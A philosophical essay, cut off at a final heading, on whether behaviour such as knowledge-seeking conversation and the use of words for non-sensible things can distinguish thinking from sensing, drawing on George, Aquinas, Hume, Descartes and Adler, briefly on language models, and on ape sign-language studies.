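# Telling thinking from sensing by behaviour: knowledge-seeking conversation and words for what cannot be sensed

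## What is the difference between thinking and only sensing?

Sensing and thinking are two ways living things know the world. Sensing is knowing particular things, either through sight, hearing, touch and the other outer senses or through powers such as memory and imagination, which work on what the outer senses take in. Thinking, as the word is used here, starts with grasping what many individuals share, such as what it is to be a cat. Whoever can do that can also join such notions into propositions ("every cat is an animal") and reason from one proposition to another. Philosophers call what is shared a universal and the power to grasp it the intellect.

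Aristotle held in the fourth century BC that thinking and sensing differ in kind. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, worked the view out in detail, and his followers, the Thomists, still defend it. Most of them add that humans are the only animals that think, and for that claim somebody has to look at what the other animals do. In 2003 the Thomist philosopher Marie George, in *Thomas Aquinas Meets Nim Chimpsky*, proposed two things to look for: conversation for the sake of knowledge, and meaningful use of words for what no sense can perceive, such as "soul" or "rights". (Nim Chimpsky was a chimpanzee in a sign-language experiment.)

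She distinguishes two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether thinkers form a basic division of living things, alongside plants and animals. She holds that philosophy can answer this on its own, just as anyone can tell plants from animals in general without a laboratory. The second is which creatures belong in that division. Science may have to help answer this, as it may in deciding whether a Venus flytrap is a plant or an animal.

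### Powers, acts and objects

Aristotle, in *On the Soul (de anima)*, sorted living things by what they can do. Plants feed and reproduce. Animals also sense. All of them have at least touch, and with it pleasure, pain and desire. Many also move about, and a small minority think. Each power requires the ones before it, so any mortal being that thinks also senses and feeds.

He explained each of these powers by starting with its object, then moving to the act, and then to the power itself. For example, nobody can inspect the power of sight directly. We know it from seeing, and we can't say what seeing is without mentioning its object, colour.

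Aquinas, in *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, adopted this rule and added a restriction. Two powers differ only if their objects differ in the respect that the powers are by nature directed at. A coloured thing may be a musician or a grammarian, a man or a stone, but we don't need one sense for seeing musicians and another for seeing stones. Anyone who argues from two sorts of object to two sorts of power therefore has to show that the objects differ in the relevant respect.

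Between the outer senses and the intellect lie the internal senses. Aquinas, in *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished*, counted four:

- The common sense compares what the separate senses take in. Neither sight nor taste can tell white from sweet, because whatever tells two things apart has to know both. By the common sense an animal is also aware that it is seeing.
- The imagination stores what the senses have taken in, so that an animal can go after food that is out of sight.
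- The estimative power notices what is useful or harmful, as when a sheep runs from a wolf.
- The memory stores what the estimative power has noticed.

Aquinas gave all four internal senses to the higher animals. Aristotle had doubted that ants, bees or grubs have any imagination. On Aquinas's account, the last two powers do more in humans. People compare cases, whereas other animals rely on instinct, and people can search their memory for something they have forgotten. But the comparison is still only between individual cases, and the internal senses, like the outer ones, work through bodily organs.

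### Three contrasts, and an imagined dog

George applies the rule about objects to thinking and finds three contrasts. First, we see or hear a particular cat, whereas the concept "cat" applies to every cat there ever was or will be. Second, what we sense changes, but the concept does not. Muffy, the cat in her example, leaves the house and eventually dies, but what it is to be a cat does not die with her, or even with the last cat. The third contrast, between material and immaterial, is harder to establish, and George gives two arguments for it.

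The first begins with the question of what makes this cat a different individual from that one. For an Aristotelian, the most basic answer is that they are made of different matter. If matter makes a thing the individual it is, then a mind that grasps what all cats share must leave the matter out, because otherwise it would grasp only one particular cat.

In her second argument, she asks the reader to imagine a dog and say whether it was big, medium or small. Someone who imagined a small dog wouldn't conclude that a Great Dane isn't a dog, so the concept "dog" must be different from the imagined dog, which had a size. The concept may include a range of sizes, say from one foot high to four, but the range as conceived has no size of its own, and it makes no sense to ask whether the notion of four feet is bigger than the notion of one foot. Since every material thing has dimensions and concepts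 have none, she concludes that concepts are entirely separate from matter.

The first half of this argument is hard to deny. A concept can't be the same thing as any one image, since any one image fits some dogs much better than others. Even a hazy image that leaves the dog's size unsettled looks more like a terrier than a Great Dane, or the other way round. The step to immateriality is much weaker. The printed word "whale" is no bigger than the printed word "mouse", and both are ink. A thing can stand for a size without having that size, so asking how big a notion is may seem odd only because it confuses what the notion is about with whatever in us carries it.

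Having different objects may not make thinking and sensing two separate powers. In the third book of *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), Aristotle distinguished water from what it is to be water, and flesh from what it is to be flesh. He wrote that we tell the hot and the cold in flesh by sense, but grasp its essential character by something else, which he said could be either a wholly separate power or one related to sense as a bent line is to the same line straightened out. George takes the contrasts to establish two quite distinct types of knowing, but Aristotle's wording here allows a closer relation.

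He also thought that nobody thinks without an image, although concepts are not images. George believes this dependence is the main reason people confuse the two. Fatigue, alcohol or a brain injury damages imagination and stops thought along with it, so people may conclude that thinking is a kind of imagining. She compares this to concluding that cooking takes place in a supermarket because a cook needs groceries. A chef without ingredients can't cook, but is still a chef. The comparison is a good warning against that inference, but it doesn't show that the intellect is separate. For that she relies on the arguments from matter and from the dog.

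### How far an animal gets without thinking

People who accept the distinction can still draw it in the wrong place by underestimating what the senses can do. George finds this mistake even among Thomists. In a 1948 textbook, Henri Renard wrongly claimed that each species of animal has always behaved in the same way. Japanese macaques are a counterexample. A young female called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes. After a year only four of the sixty animals had taken it up, but after five years almost all the younger ones had. Renard and others like him assumed that all animal behaviour comes from either instinct or intelligence, and overlooked that animals can learn through their senses.

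In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished experience from art, by which he meant a skill based on general knowledge. Experience comes from many memories of the same thing. A healer with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and a number of others when they had a particular illness. A healer who has the art makes the universal judgement that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the illness. Aristotle thought that other animals have a little experience but no art.

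In practice, people with experience often do better than people with only theory. A doctor treating Callias has no use for a theory about people like Callias if he can't recognise the case in front of him. But people with only experience know that something works and can't explain why. Aristotle thought that this is also why they can't teach it.

Everyday life is full of this. Ask a very good cook for a recipe, George points out, and the answer may be a little of this and a little of that. People tie their shoes without studying knot theory and ride bicycles without the principle of the gyroscope. She explains some famous animal feats in the same way. A laboratory-raised raven sees, for the first time, a piece of food hanging from its branch on a string. It pulls up a length, holds it down with its foot, pulls again, and so gets the food. The raven can see the food on the end. From sticks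 and worms it has learned that pulling one end of a thing usually brings the other end closer, that heavy things fall when it lets go, and that its feet can hold as well as its bill. It only has to put pulling and holding together in its imagination. (By one account, she notes, the ravens first made some less successful attempts, such as flying past and snatching at the meat.)

Her chimpanzee does something similar at a termite nest. It sees that its fingers are too thick for the hole and that a twig is thinner, and it imagines the twig going in. When it tries the twig, it feels the leaves catch and strips them off.

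These explanations are plausible, but they are reconstructions, and George offers no observation that would distinguish a raven that thinks from one that imagines. They also require more imagination than Aquinas allowed animals. He denied that animals other than humans can combine images into something they have never seen, as people do when they picture a golden mountain. A chimpanzee that pictures a twig inside a nest before trying it comes close to doing this. The more imagination can do, the weaker the evidence that a clever solution to a problem required thinking. George therefore abandons tools and puzzles as tests and uses conversation instead. Aristotle's marks of art, giving the cause and teaching it, also support this choice, since both are hard to do without words.

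### A difference of degree?

All of this assumes that grasping a universal is something more than having images and habits. George Berkeley and David Hume, empiricists who traced all our ideas to experience, denied this. Berkeley wrote in 1710 that he could find no abstract general ideas in himself. He thought a general idea was a particular idea used to stand for others of its kind, as a geometer draws a line an inch long to prove something about lines of every length. Hume adopted this view in 1739 and explained how it could work. He argued that once we have used one name for many similar things, hearing the name brings to mind an image of one of them, along with a habit of picturing others as needed. If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and says that all triangles have three equal angles, they will at once think of triangles that don't fit and correct themselves.

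Hume has an answer to the exercise of imagining a dog. He could grant that the dog he pictured was small and that Great Danes are dogs. His thought was general because he was ready to picture a Great Dane as soon as somebody brought up size. Asking how big that readiness is makes no more sense than asking how big a concept is. So the exercise refutes the view that a concept is a single image, but not the view that it is an image plus a habit.

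A Thomist will say that the habit has to pick out dogs and leave out wolves and cats, and that this already requires grasping what dogs have in common. Hume would answer that resemblance is enough, and that a creature can notice resemblance by sense. But noticing that two things resemble each other is plainly not always the same as knowing in what respect they do. If it were, the two arguments would seem to me about even in the case of dogs.

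George takes an example from the primatologist David Premack. An animal may group apples with apples, and even fruit with fruit, without understanding that every apple is a fruit but not every fruit is an apple. Notions such as a right are the most difficult to explain on Hume's account, because there is nothing obvious to picture. George herself says that such notions depend on images indirectly, as when we understand "immaterial" by negating something material that we can imagine.

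Psychologists have since developed the empiricist view further. In 1999 Lawrence Barsalou proposed that the brain stores partial records of perception, such as a thing's colour apart from its shape, and that having a concept means being able to re-run these records in new combinations. He meant this to cover propositions and negation too, so the theory is no longer limited to single mental pictures, but abstract concepts remain difficult to explain this way.

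In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, is one of degree and not of kind. George finds these terms unclear, and asks whether a bat with its echolocation differs from a dog in degree or in kind. In *Minds and Brains* (2004), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler offers a way to clarify them. He calls a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference of degree explains it, and radical if none does. Steam, one might say, differs from water in kind, but only superficially, because a difference of degree in temperature explains it. If larger and more complex brains explain why humans have concepts, then humans differ from apes in kind, but only superficially.

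### What the tests need

George and Adler both believe that the difference is radical because the intellect is immaterial. Adler says that we see with our eyes and the visual cortex but do not think with the brain, even though we cannot think without it. A test for thought needs only a difference in kind between thinking and sensing, even a superficial one, whether or not the intellect is immaterial. If neuroscientists explained concepts completely in terms of nerve cells, some creatures would still have concepts and others would not, and one could still ask what the first group do that the second can't. If Darwin was right and there is no break anywhere, a test could still mark a point on a scale, though passing it would mean less than George wants.

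Adler made his claim that conceptual thought is immaterial depend on a test. Alan Turing had proposed that an interrogator put written questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which was which. Adler bet that no machine would ever pass, and promised that if one did, he would concede that machines think as humans do and that physical processes can explain conceptual thought. This promise is hard to reconcile with his closing remarks, where he calls any machine's performance a counterfeit, however good.

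### What a language model is

When George wrote, the candidates were apes, dolphins and parrots. Now there are also language models. A language model is a program that continues text. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Engineers cut an enormous body of human writing into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and have the program assign a probability to every piece that might come next. After "she poured the tea into the", "cup" should get a high probability and "senate" a low one. A training procedure compares these probabilities with the piece that actually follows, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right piece more probable. It repeats this throughout the text. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample dialogues and on ratings of its answers, so that it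 answers people helpfully. A text-only model does not see or hear. It takes in numbers that stand for words or parts of words and puts out more of them. Many current systems also take in images and sound.

A text-only model that could think would be an exception to Aristotle's series, in which whatever thinks also senses. In *De Anima* he wrote that nobody can learn or understand anything without sense perception. George likewise holds that words are meaningless unless their user can refer back, directly or indirectly, to something imaginable. By that standard a text-only model understands none of its words, and George could conclude this without running either of her tests. Hume would have had to agree, since he held that all our simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions.

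## What do the tests ask a creature to do?

George's first criterion is that an animal with concepts should be able to take a position on an issue and give a reason for it, because whoever has concepts can also reason with them. She says only a thinker could do this.

A test for thought can give a false pass to a creature that doesn't think, or a false fail to one that does. George worries that this criterion would produce false fails. She pictures a full scientific or philosophical discussion, in which people keep to one narrow question and give reasons for what they say, and she finds that a little much to expect of ordinary people. Any philosophy teacher, she remarks, has students who can hardly get beyond "I feel" assertions, and nobody doubts that these students think.

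This is a stricter standard than the one she started with. A five-year-old who says "that's not fair, she had two" has taken a position and given a reason. So the objection works against discussion as philosophers practise it, but much less against giving reasons.

### Conversation for the sake of knowledge

In place of formal discussion George puts ordinary conversation, though only conversation of a certain sort. It has two marks:

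- **Connection:** the speakers' statements hang together and concern one subject, broadly construed.
- **Motive:** the speakers want to share and acquire knowledge that isn't practical, or at least isn't of use in the near future.

The standard for connection is lenient. In *Humans and Apes*, a later paper, George gives an example that fails it, in which one person asks how the weather has been and the other answers that figs are sweet. Real conversations also wander, sometimes with little more than association linking one topic to the next. But people often notice and say that they are changing the subject or went off on a tangent, which they couldn't do without some idea of what the subject was.

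Her example of a conversation that passes is small talk. One speaker reports having seen a crazy woman in the supermarket, stacking coffee cans in the middle of the aisle. The subject is of no practical use to either speaker. The listener asks how the speaker knows that the woman didn't work there. The question stays on the subject and addresses something the speaker had assumed without saying it, and the answer will give the listener only a better idea of what happened. The speaker replies that the woman was mixing different brands in the stack, and that the manager came over to ask her what she thought she was doing. Each remark gives a separate reason to think the woman didn't work there, and neither has any more practical use than the earlier lines.

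The reply is the best evidence of thought in the exchange. Mixing the brands is a reason to think the woman wasn't on the staff only if people who stack shelves for a living generally keep brands apart. Neither speaker states this assumption, but the reply depends on it. Hume would say that a habit of expecting tidy shelves is enough to produce the reply. So the small talk contains a position, a challenge to it and two reasons, and it would meet the criterion that George had just set aside as too demanding.

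A salesman explaining the advantages and disadvantages of a vacuum cleaner to somebody who needs one may keep to his subject better than the two friends do, and give more reasons. George still says this isn't the sort of conversation that makes a good test, because the buyer needs the information now. The same is true when a friend gives that buyer the same advice. But if the friend gives it to someone who isn't buying, and says to keep it in mind in case they ever need a vacuum cleaner, George treats it differently, as general knowledge that might prove useful at some unforeseen time. The same words can therefore be said with or without the right motive, depending on what the listener needs, and nobody could score them from a transcript alone.

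A request for food or drink is the easiest case. Lana, a chimpanzee who typed symbols on a keyboard, saw an experimenter called Tim outside her room with a Coke. She asked the vending machine for Coke, but it had none. She then asked to drink Tim's Coke in the room, and he said no. When she asked to drink "this" out of the room, Tim asked what she wanted to drink, and she typed that she wanted to drink Coke out of the room. He opened the door and they shared it. Lana's trainers recorded this as her first conversation. It also fits the definition used by Timothy Gill, who worked with her and took conversation to be mainly a way of solving problems.

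The exchange is fairly well connected, since nearly every line is about one Coke and Lana supplies the missing word when Tim asks for it. But she isn't conversing to gain knowledge, because everything she types is a way of getting the drink. George says a simple conversation, such as a child can have, about whether various drinks are good for your health would have convinced her that Lana understood the concepts behind the symbols.

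### Why the motive matters

George accepts that practical talk can involve thought, but talk that rests on abstract ideas can look the same from outside as talk that doesn't. An animal can learn by association alone to present a symbol to get what it wants, just as it can learn to press a button. The salesman's sales talk is therefore poor evidence that he thinks, although he surely does. Association is a much weaker explanation when there is nothing to get.

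She also needs a reason to expect thinkers to have this motive. She says that humans naturally want to understand the world better and know, at least implicitly, that other people do too, which is why they converse. In her 2003 paper, George derives this from a general rule that abilities come with a desire to use them. A raven's wings, for example, would be useless if it had no urge to flap them. On this view, a creature that had concepts and had learned some way of talking would eventually talk to gain knowledge.

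I find the rule plausible for evolved animals, but it doesn't show that curiosity and concepts always go together. A creature that thinks might care only about food. Another might want to know what is making a noise behind a door, with no further use for the answer, without grasping any universal.

George deals with part of this problem when she discusses gossip. She argues that gossip involves universals even though it is about particular people, because it always contains at least an implicit moral judgement, and such judgements use universal notions. She classes talk about one's own feelings as practical, because the speaker wants approval, correction or consolation, or wants to vent. So a good deal of what close friends say to each other, including some of the most thoughtful things, would not count as a pass. This does no harm if the test is only meant to pick out clear cases of thought,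 but it makes a fail harder to interpret.

### Regular behaviour, and no simpler explanation

George wants an animal that regularly asks its teachers questions plainly aimed at knowledge for its own sake, and regularly tells them things in order to add to what they know. In *Monkey business*, a MercatorNet interview, she discussed Hiasl, a chimpanzee for whom campaigners had sought human rights in an Austrian court. She said that if Hiasl conversed every day, sharing knowledge and seeking to understand the world, he would not be essentially different from us and should have human rights, but she rather doubted that he could do this.

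She insists on regularity because an animal that makes signs all day will occasionally produce something that looks like a remark, and isolated remarks have simpler explanations, such as association. In the MercatorNet interview she adapts an example from Herbert Terrace, who ran the experiment with Nim. A trainer could teach a pigeon to press four coloured squares in a fixed order for food. If somebody then wrote one word of "give nice pigeon corn" on each square, the pigeon would be typing a sentence, but nobody would think it knew the language. Similarly, a pupil can learn to circle H2O when a science test mentions water without knowing that the H stands for hydrogen.

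Habit is another explanation. An animal trained to name things on request may keep naming them when nobody asks, much as dogs keep doing tricks after the treats have stopped. It may also be playing, or it may enjoy its trainers' attention. As long as explanations like these are sufficient, George won't infer thought. Adler (2005) states the rule behind this in *The Confusion of the Animalists*, an essay from the 1970s, and traces it to William of Ockham and Lloyd Morgan. The rule is that we should posit a power nobody can observe only if the behaviour can't be explained without it.

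Most people would fail if this rule were applied to them one sentence at a time. The friend may have told the supermarket story out of habit, or to get a laugh. But habit, play and a liking for attention explain only why somebody speaks, not how the speaker came up with the mixed brands as an answer to that particular question. Of the alternatives to thought, only association could explain that, and it would have to be very elaborate.

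A chimpanzee that gave the answer about the brands, and equally good ones all day, purely to be petted would fail George's definition because it didn't want to share knowledge. Yet it would be very hard to deny that it was thinking. A creature's motive is useful evidence when it says little and a trained routine might explain its words. When the conversation is rich enough, the reasons the creature gives seem to me better evidence than its motive.

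Failure also counts differently for humans. People with the most severe intellectual disabilities and people in a vegetative state don't converse in this way. In the MercatorNet interview, George grants this but says they retain the root capacity for language. She is therefore testing kinds of creature rather than individuals, and she can excuse an individual's failure only because she already knows that humans are a thinking kind.

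### Words for what no sense can perceive

George's remaining criterion is that an animal with more than sense knowledge should be able to use words for things that cannot be sensed, such as "God", "soul", "integrity" and "rights", in meaningful sentences. She adds that if anybody finds an animal that can argue for extending human rights to animals, she will be the first to see that it gets those rights.

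How hard this test is to pass depends almost entirely on what "meaningful" requires, which she doesn't define. Saying the word "soul" can't be enough, since a parrot could do that. On a lenient reading, the sentence only has to make sense in the context where the animal says it. Her own example is much harder to match, because arguing for rights means taking a position and giving reasons.

Adler had already used much the same criterion, writing that only humans use words for imperceptible objects such as right and wrong, liberty and equality, or infinity and eternity. He also said more than George about how a creature could learn such words. A child learns "dog" while the dog is lying at her feet, but she learns "kindergarten" before she has seen one, when somebody tells her it is a place where you go to play with other children. Nobody can point to justice, so she can learn that word only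 by description. Adler therefore told researchers to look for words that a chimpanzee had learned by description and check whether any named something imperceptible. He also asked whether chimpanzees could use words such as "is not" and "if ... then", since nobody can build complete sentences without such words.

Learning a word by description doesn't prove much if the word names something that can be seen. The chimpanzee Sarah learned the token for "brown" from tokens meaning "brown color of chocolate", with nothing brown in sight. George replies that Sarah only had to remember chocolate and link the new token to its colour. It is much less clear what an animal would have to remember to learn "justice" this way.

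### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes proposed testing for a mind by conversation in 1637, long before George. The fifth part of his *Discourse on Method* presents it as one of two ways to tell a real human from a machine made to look like one. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives both passages in French and in Massey's translation.

Descartes held that such a machine could never use words or other signs as we do to tell others our thoughts. He allowed that it might produce fitting words, such as asking what you wanted to say to it when you touched it in one place, or crying out that you were hurting it when you touched it in another. But it could not arrange words in enough different ways to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest humans can.

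His companion test, of action, is that a machine might do some things as well as we do or better, but would fail at others, showing that it did not act from understanding. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument that serves in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. He applied the same reasoning to animals that do some things more skilfully than we do. If their skill came from a mind, they would have more mind than any of us and would do better at everything, but they show no skill at all in many other things. He compared them to a clock, which is made of wheels and springs and keeps time better than we can.

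A wide range of competent behaviour is better evidence of understanding than one brilliant performance, so the general idea behind the last argument is sound. But the argument assumes that a mind good at one thing must be good at everything, which isn't true of people.

Descartes's language test depends on the range of things a creature can respond to, whereas George's depends on the creature's motive. The salesman would pass Descartes's test as easily as the two friends, provided he could also respond to talk about the weather. Lana would fail because she can respond to so little, not because she wants a drink. George discussed Descartes's test in *Descartes's language test for rationality* (2009), a reply to Michael Miller, and she refers readers there for more on her own test.

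Some of Descartes's wording suggests a purpose. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours*, takes "declare our thoughts" to mean that the machine must express a thought of its own volition. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, he finds three features in human speech: the surroundings don't cause it, it has no limit, and it is still appropriate. He also quotes Géraud de Cordemoy, who extended the test in 1668. Cordemoy would believe that another body had a mind like his if its signs didn't depend on the state it was in, gave him new ideas, and followed on from his own signs. This comes close to George, since a request for food depends on the state of whoever makes it and so wouldn't count. But Cordemoy looks at the signs themselves and what the listener gets from them, whereas George also requires that the speaker want to share or gain knowledge.

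### Adler's test, and what he would concede

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, a lecture given in Aspen in August 1967, Adler (2007) used what he called "the conversational test" to ask whether matter can think. He said Descartes had promised to admit he was wrong if anyone built a machine that could converse as people do. That promise is really Adler's. The passage in the *Discourse* doesn't contain it, and says only that one cannot conceive of such a machine.

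In *The Challenge to the Computer*, a chapter from his 1967 book, Adler (2004) says the machine must converse in an ordinary language such as English, with the flexible and unpredictable give-and-take of human talk. It needn't work as a brain does, just as an aeroplane needn't fly as a bird does. Its builders may give it only "infant programming", some fixed connections like those a baby is born with, and it must learn English and how to converse from there. It passes if it can take a person's place in Turing's game so well that the interrogator can only guess which hidden player is the machine. In the Adler lecture, he says an interrogator would have to be right 85 or 90 per cent of the time to show that he wasn't guessing.

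Adler's bet implied that success would prove that matter can think. On his account, even repeated failures would only make it more probable that matter cannot. Yet he expected a decisive answer, one way or the other, within fifty to a hundred and fifty years, which is hard to square with his view that only a success could be decisive.

Adler saw that somebody could avoid the conclusion by saying that a successful machine must have something immaterial in it too. He granted that this is logically possible but called it fanciful, because we would have built the machine step by step out of material components. He accepted that if a machine succeeded, he would have to go back over his own argument for immateriality and look for the mistake. A talking dolphin would show that dolphins have concepts, but he would not have to re-examine that argument, because the dolphin might have an immaterial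 part, as he believed humans do.

The concession depends on treating humans and machines alike. Adler argues that we infer that people have conceptual thought because they speak in propositions, so we would be equally justified in inferring it of a machine that learned to do the same. A critic could reply that we don't rely on speech alone with people. In the MercatorNet interview, George says that we know what a person is from the inside, because we are persons ourselves, and nobody has that advantage with a machine.

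| Test | What it demands | What counts as a pass | Motive required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| George: reasons | Taking a position and giving a reason for it | Defending a view on some issue | No |
| George: conversation | Connected talk on one subject, moved by a wish to share or gain knowledge of no near use | Regular talk like the supermarket exchange, with no simpler explanation | Yes |
| George: non-sensible words | Meaningful sentences with words such as "soul" or "rights" | Arguing that animals should have rights | No |
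| Descartes: language | Apt replies to whatever anyone says | Responding as widely as the dullest human can | No, though he speaks of declaring thoughts |
| Descartes: action | Competence in all the situations of life | Acting as widely as reason allows humans to act | No |
| Adler: conversation | Human-like talk in ordinary language, learned from "infant programming" | Leaving the interrogator to guess | No |

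Because of the difference in the last column, the same performance can pass one test and fail another. In Turing's game, as the Adler lecture describes it, the hidden players may lie, and their whole aim is to escape detection. Someone who plays it well is talking in order to win, which is an immediate, practical goal. Even the human player's side of the conversation would therefore not pass by George's standard.

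## Has any animal talked in order to know, and would that show thought?

The argument behind George's conversation test has four steps, though she doesn't set them out in this form:

1. Knowledge through the senses serves an animal's present needs, such as food, safety, mating and company.
2. Talk that seeks or shares knowledge for its own sake serves no present need.
3. Habit, play and a liking for attention explain a stray remark of this kind, but not regular, connected talk.
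4. So a creature that regularly talks this way has a power beyond its senses, namely thought.

Aquinas nearly stated the premise about the senses in the *Summa Theologiae*. He wrote that other animals have senses to get what they need to live, while humans also have them for the sake of knowing, and that only humans enjoy the beauty of what they perceive for its own sake. George takes a milder view, accepting that apes are curious but seeing their curiosity as a practical interest in things. She says that nothing in their use of signs shows wonder, or even the humbler interest people take in gossip and the news.

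An animal could undermine this argument without passing the test. If it went to some trouble to learn things it had no use for, and we had no reason to think it grasped universals, then wanting useless knowledge would not be a mark of thought. But most of the evidence concerns animals that talk, and most of those are apes.

### Lana and Nim

Chimpanzees' vocal tracts aren't suited to speech, so since the 1960s researchers have taught them to use signs from American Sign Language, plastic chips that stand for words, or keyboards marked with arbitrary symbols called lexigrams. Duane Rumbaugh, who led the project in which Lana asked for Tim's Coke, examined her conversations in detail with his colleagues, and George quotes his conclusion. Rumbaugh found that Lana conversed when she needed to get something exceptional or when the usual delivery of food and drink had gone wrong. She had never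 commented at length on this or that, as children and adults do when their attention wanders. She did ask one kind of question, what a thing was called, and then used the name to request it.

Lana could ask someone for information she lacked and use the answer. She had the means to ask about things she didn't want, but Rumbaugh never saw her do it.

The fullest record of a signing ape comes from Terrace's project with the chimpanzee Nim, described in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979). Nim lived from the age of two weeks among people who signed to him and to each other, and he had learned 125 signs by the time he was nearly four. From his 18th to his 35th month, his teachers wrote down more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs. In this written record, the order of the signs was far from random and looked a good deal like grammar. "More" usually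 came before the thing he wanted more of, and verbs usually came before "me".

Then the team went through three and a half hours of videotape from nine sessions and checked what the teacher had signed just before Nim did. They compared the results with published figures for children whose utterances were about as short as his.

| | Nim | Children at a similar stage |
|---|---|---|
| Utterances that follow the adult's without a clear pause | 87% | 69% |
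| Utterances that repeat all or part of the adult's and add nothing | 39% of those that follow the adult's, or about 34% of all | 18% of all |
| Utterances that repeat part of the adult's and add something | 7% | 21% |
| Utterances that overlap with the adult's | 71% | Very few interruptions, though data are scarce |
| Mean length | Between 1.1 and 1.6 signs for 19 months | About the same at first, then growing |

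None of Nim's teachers had noticed how much he imitated and interrupted them.

George, relying on Terrace's book about the project, says that only about ten per cent of Nim's utterances were spontaneous rather than prompted by something the trainer had just signed. By itself this isn't very damaging, because people in conversation also follow on from what somebody has just said, and small children do so more than two thirds of the time. The figures in the table also imply that around half of Nim's replies contained none of the teacher's signs, so he was not simply copying.

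The low share of replies that added something is stronger evidence against him. A child often reuses part of what she hears and adds to it. Nim seldom added anything, and when he did, it was mostly with a few all-purpose signs such as "me", "hug" and "eat". His longer utterances also added little. A child might expand "sit chair" to "sit daddy chair", which tells the listener who is sitting, but Nim expanded "play me" to "play me Nim", which names him twice. In his longest utterance, of sixteen signs, he asked repeatedly for an orange.

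George adopts the linguist Ray Jackendoff's explanation that apes don't elaborate on a subject because their utterances average about two signs at most, which is too short for anyone to do so. She is willing to raise the figure to four, because a signer can change a sign's meaning by moving it differently. The gorilla Koko apparently did this when she moved the sign for "sip" towards her teacher to mean "you sip". But short utterances don't explain why apes ask so little, because two signs are enough for "what that?", a question that Washoe's teachers, at least, put to her constantly.

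Washoe was the first chimpanzee to learn many signs, and she made the most famous remarks in the record. Roger Fouts, who worked with her, reported that she signed "water bird" when somebody asked her what a swan was. Terrace and colleagues point out that she may have given two separate answers, naming the water and then the bird. In a film, she signs "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup. Her teacher points first to the doll and then to the cup, and in the scene just before, the teacher drills her on a baby in a shoe and an apple in a hat. Koko also appears in the films, and her teacher had just made every sign that Koko made. The team admits that a few films are much weaker evidence than nine sessions of tape, but it seems reasonable to assume that film-makers picked good examples.

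### Do apes ever just comment?

Terrace and his colleagues concluded that an ape uses its signs mainly to obtain some reward, and much less to identify things or convey information. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* counts an arbitrary symbol as a word only if its user employs it conversationally, to pass on information, and by this definition only humans have words. An ape that only makes requests has no words, however many signs it knows. But the definition excludes apes only if they do nothing with their signs except make requests.

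In *Nonhuman Primates do Declare!* (2011), Heidi Lyn and colleagues compared two bonobos and a chimpanzee with two children, looking for declaratives, meaning comments and statements rather than requests. The apes spontaneously produced a lower proportion of declaratives than the children did, but both apes and children named objects, commented on other individuals, and referred to past and future events.

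Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to use the keyboard as an infant while people were trying to teach his mother. Patricia Greenfield and Sue Savage-Rumbaugh studied his use of it and reported in 1990 that about 96 per cent of his utterances were requests, so only about 4 per cent were anything else. Esteban Rivas analysed videotapes of Washoe and four other signing chimpanzees and found in 2005 that they also signed mostly to get things.

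For the comments that remain, George went through the published lists and found mostly names and short expressions of feeling. Koko signed "smell stink" about cooked broccoli, and "cut tree" while a companion cut celery. The chimpanzee Dar signed "coffee" to himself when he saw someone outside drinking it. The orangutan Chantek signed "Jeannie Chantek chase" to another person in the kitchen, which might have been the start of a story, but the exchange went no further. George thinks habit and the pleasure of contact with a teacher are enough to explain all these comments. Savage-Rumbaugh herself reported that when a training task began, her chimpanzees started naming the items before anyone asked.

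Researchers who worked with Washoe's group draw a different conclusion. *Contingency in requests of signing chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2012) describes animals that comment on their surroundings, start games with one another, adjust their replies to what their partner does, and sign to themselves when alone. A liking for attention does not easily explain signing alone, but habit or play can, and George says that people and animals generally enjoy doing what has become habitual. Together, her alternative explanations can account for almost any single remark. Only regularity counts against them, and she never says how regular the remarks would have to be.

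*Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* sorts 131 chimpanzee utterances from caregivers' logs into seven functions. Responses were the largest group, at 31 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in hearing children and 10.5 per cent in deaf children. The chimpanzees' share was probably higher because caregivers ask them so many questions. One day a caregiver offered the chimpanzee Tatu a choice of apple, banana or peach, and she signed "pear". Another day, when a maintenance man Tatu knew was there, a caregiver asked her who he was, and she signed "friend". The caregiver then asked whether he was a boy or a girl, and Tatu signed "boy".

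The answer "pear" wasn't an echo of anything the caregiver had just signed. But it was about food, and the answer "boy" told the caregiver nothing new. Nearly everyone who questions a signing ape already knows the answer. An animal that spends years in such exchanges learns that people ask in order to hear the right sign, and gets little chance to learn that one can ask in order to find out. (Parents quiz their children in the same way, but they also ask where the child has left her shoes.)

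*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* collects cases of apes pointing to inform or to share attention. Many of these cases have the same limitation, such as when the chimpanzee Gua pointed to her nose after somebody asked where it was. A better example is Matata, Kanzi's adoptive mother, who sometimes pointed towards distant noises while walking in the woods. Her companions may not have noticed the noises, and no reward was in sight.

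Wild chimpanzees also seem to tell each other things. When they come upon a dangerous snake, they call more often if their companions don't know about it, and *Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees* counts this as a form of declarative communication. If that is right, chimpanzees have some grasp of who lacks a piece of information, and they supply it. But this sharing of knowledge fails George's test, though only because its motive is practical. The Thomist can also attribute the behaviour to the estimative power, which notices danger.

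Part of the shortage of comments comes from the way researchers look for them. To work out what a wild ape's gesture means, they note what the other ape does next, and whether the first ape then stops gesturing and seems satisfied. If a gesture regularly ends when the other ape moves closer, they take it to mean something like "come here". *Are ape gestures like words?* points out that this method can find only requests, because an ape making a comment isn't asking for anything in particular, so no outcome would show that the comment had succeeded. This limit applies to studies of gestures in the wild, but people who lived with Nim or Lana could have recorded a comment whenever they saw one.

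### Two defences of the apes

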